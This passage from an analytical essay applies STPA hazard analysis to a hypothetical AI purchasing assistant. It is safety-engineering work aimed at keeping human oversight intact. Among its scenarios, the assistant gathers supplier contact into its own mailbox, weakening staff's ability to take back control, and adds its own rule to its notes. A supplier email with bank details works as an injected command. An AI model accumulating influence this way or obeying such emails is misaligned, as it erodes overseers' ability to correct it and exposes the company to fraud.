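It also can't negotiate a discount or ask about a replacement for a discontinued product. Some of the lost messages matter for safety. For example, the assistant can't warn the finance department when a supplier's email gives new bank details and looks fraudulent. The analyst can find this gap with the "not provided" type and add a fourth message, but each such gap has to be fixed separately. A free-text comments box would avoid that work, but it would make the list of possible messages open-ended again.

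A closed list also doesn't ensure that the analyst considers the right contexts. Two orders in a row can combine in 100 million ways, and an order that is harmless alone may be hazardous after another. Closing the list is probably still the best repair for a narrow job like this one, because it prevents actions the analyst never imagined. But a company that wants a general-purpose agent would give up most of what it wants the agent for by closing the list.

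### Making lost control a hazard

Over several months, the assistant asks suppliers to write only to its email address. Prices, passwords and delivery arrangements end up in its mailbox. Nothing has gone over budget, run out or leaked, so none of the three listed hazards has occurred. But the staff are losing the ability to do the purchasing themselves.

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts who find an important unsafe action with no matching hazard to consider whether the list of hazards is incomplete. The analyst could add a hazard for the loss of people's ability to correct the system. Let R be the time that staff would need to take over purchasing, and let T be the longest that the company can manage without it. The system is in a hazardous state when

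R > T

If the company's supplies last five working days, T is five days. If restoring contact with each supplier takes half a day, the staff can recover ten suppliers in time but not eleven, so moving the eleventh to the assistant's address is an unsafe control action. The company can easily prevent the build-up by copying supplier emails to a shared mailbox, which keeps R low.

This repair treats the accumulation of influence as a hazard even before it causes any other harm. The method doesn't have to change, since Leveson and Thomas let users define hazards broadly. But someone has to measure R, and the only reliable way may be to have staff occasionally do the purchasing without the assistant. The repair can also conflict with the reason for having an assistant, because people who no longer do a job get slower at it.

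Measuring R also doesn't show whether people will notice that they need to step in. A company that could replace the assistant in a day might still leave it running for a year because its reports look fine.

### Drawing the agent twice

The original analysis includes the assistant only as a controller that issues orders and emails. But a finance manager can set the assistant's budget, ban a supplier or suspend the assistant, so to the manager, the assistant is part of the controlled process.

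STPA allows both roles in one diagram, as when a flight crew takes instructions from air traffic control and gives commands to the aircraft.

Suppose the manager bans a supplier after finding that its cleaning fluid is dangerous. The assistant places no new orders with that supplier, but a standing order from the spring keeps delivering the fluid every week. The analyst can describe this as a good command from the manager that the assistant didn't fully carry out or, one level down, as the assistant's failure to cancel an order. Cancelling wasn't on the analyst's original list of commands. Leveson and Thomas recommend checking that each controller has the commands it needs for its responsibilities, and adding the manager's ban to the diagram makes the missing command much easier to notice. The analyst would also need to add a hazard, because the original three don't cover dangerous products.

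The diagram now has six commands, three for the manager and three for the assistant, which give 24 questions instead of eight. Some dangers will appear twice, once for each role.

Supplier emails also need an arrow in the diagram. They are meant to inform the assistant, but an email with instructions to pay a different account may work as a command. Leveson and Thomas say that analysts who confuse commands with feedback usually reach the same scenarios anyway, because a later step examines faulty feedback. Mislabeling the arrow is therefore probably not a serious problem, as long as the diagram includes it.

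The best published support for changing the diagram comes from *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, which keeps the four types but puts the AI safety tool itself in the diagram. The controllers in this diagram include the language model, the layer that checks the model's output and the engineer on call. The hazards it identifies include a set of governing principles that changes between runs. The study shows that a new diagram can reveal new hazards without a new type, but it didn't compare the diagram with new prompts, so it doesn't show which helps more.

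### Repeating the analysis after a change

A few months later, the company gives the assistant access to its calendar so that it can schedule deliveries. The assistant can now invite a driver into the building at a time when nobody is there. An analysis done before the change would not include this command.

The obvious remedy, repeating the analysis whenever the model, its tools or its permissions change, takes a lot of time. When Pumfrey and a colleague used SHARD on a computer-assisted braking system, the analysis and redesign took about 300 hours. They examined 73 deviations in nine data flows, and had to repeat much of the work at least twice because changes to the design invalidated it. If the assistant's developer released a new model every month, one engineer working full-time couldn't finish an analysis of that length before the next release.

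They also tried to save time by continuing the analysis as if their proposed changes were already in the design. This produced several drafts that contradicted themselves and the latest drawings. Pumfrey concluded that each analysis must refer to one frozen version of the design. For the purchasing assistant, that means recording the exact model, tools and permissions.

Analysts don't have to start again every time the system changes. Thomas's links from variables to hazards show which parts a change affects. Pumfrey found that a system's inputs and outputs often stay the same even when designers rework everything between them. By the same reasoning, if a new model has the same tools, the list of commands stays the same, and the analyst mainly has to redo the loss scenarios and tests. This is less true of open-ended commands, because a more capable model may write emails that the old one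 couldn't, and so create dangers that the analyst had reasonably ignored.

Some changes happen without a release. For example, the assistant might add "accept the supplier's first offer" to its own notes and follow it from then on. IEC recommends reviewing HAZOP studies at regular intervals as well as at later stages of a system's life, and IChemE's *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* gives chemical engineers guidance on these reviews. Regular reviews would eventually catch the assistant's new rule, but possibly after months of bad purchases.

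### Complete types and false assurance

Each repair exposed a danger that the original analysis was likely to miss, and all five dangers fit the existing types.

| Unsafe control action by the assistant | Repair that exposes it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a contract that commits more than the remaining budget | Prompt for other actions | Provided |
| Does not warn the finance department of a likely fraud | Closed list | Not provided |
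| Moves an eleventh supplier to its own mailbox | Hazard of lost control | Provided |
| Does not cancel an order with a banned supplier | Agent drawn in both roles | Not provided |
| Invites a driver when nobody is there | Repeated analysis | Provided |

Leveson and Thomas would expect this, since they hold that no other category exists. An analyst can still add prompts without adding types, by treating "to the wrong recipient" and "together with something else" as further subcategories of "provided". The engineers in Pumfrey's trial would probably object if the list grew much longer.

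The opposing view is that the types give false assurance. A search found nobody who argues this in print about the four types, although critics of software HAZOP came close by calling its lists incomplete. Primatech warns that people who select deviations from a standard set by rote will probably miss important ones. The same could happen in STPA, because once an analyst has filled in all four columns for every command, the table looks complete even if unsafe control actions are missing.

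The claim that the types are complete is true, so it isn't false assurance in itself. But Leveson and Thomas also list among STPA's advantages that it includes software and human operators, "ensuring that the hazard analysis includes all potential causal factors in losses". A complete set of types doesn't support this claim about hazard coverage. A reader who sees both claims in the same handbook could easily take the proof of the first as proof of the second.

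Analysts can make that mistake less likely by writing the assumptions at the top of each table: the model version, the tools, the permissions and the list of hazards. A manager who saw "can send any email" there, but no row about contracts below it, would have reason to question the table.
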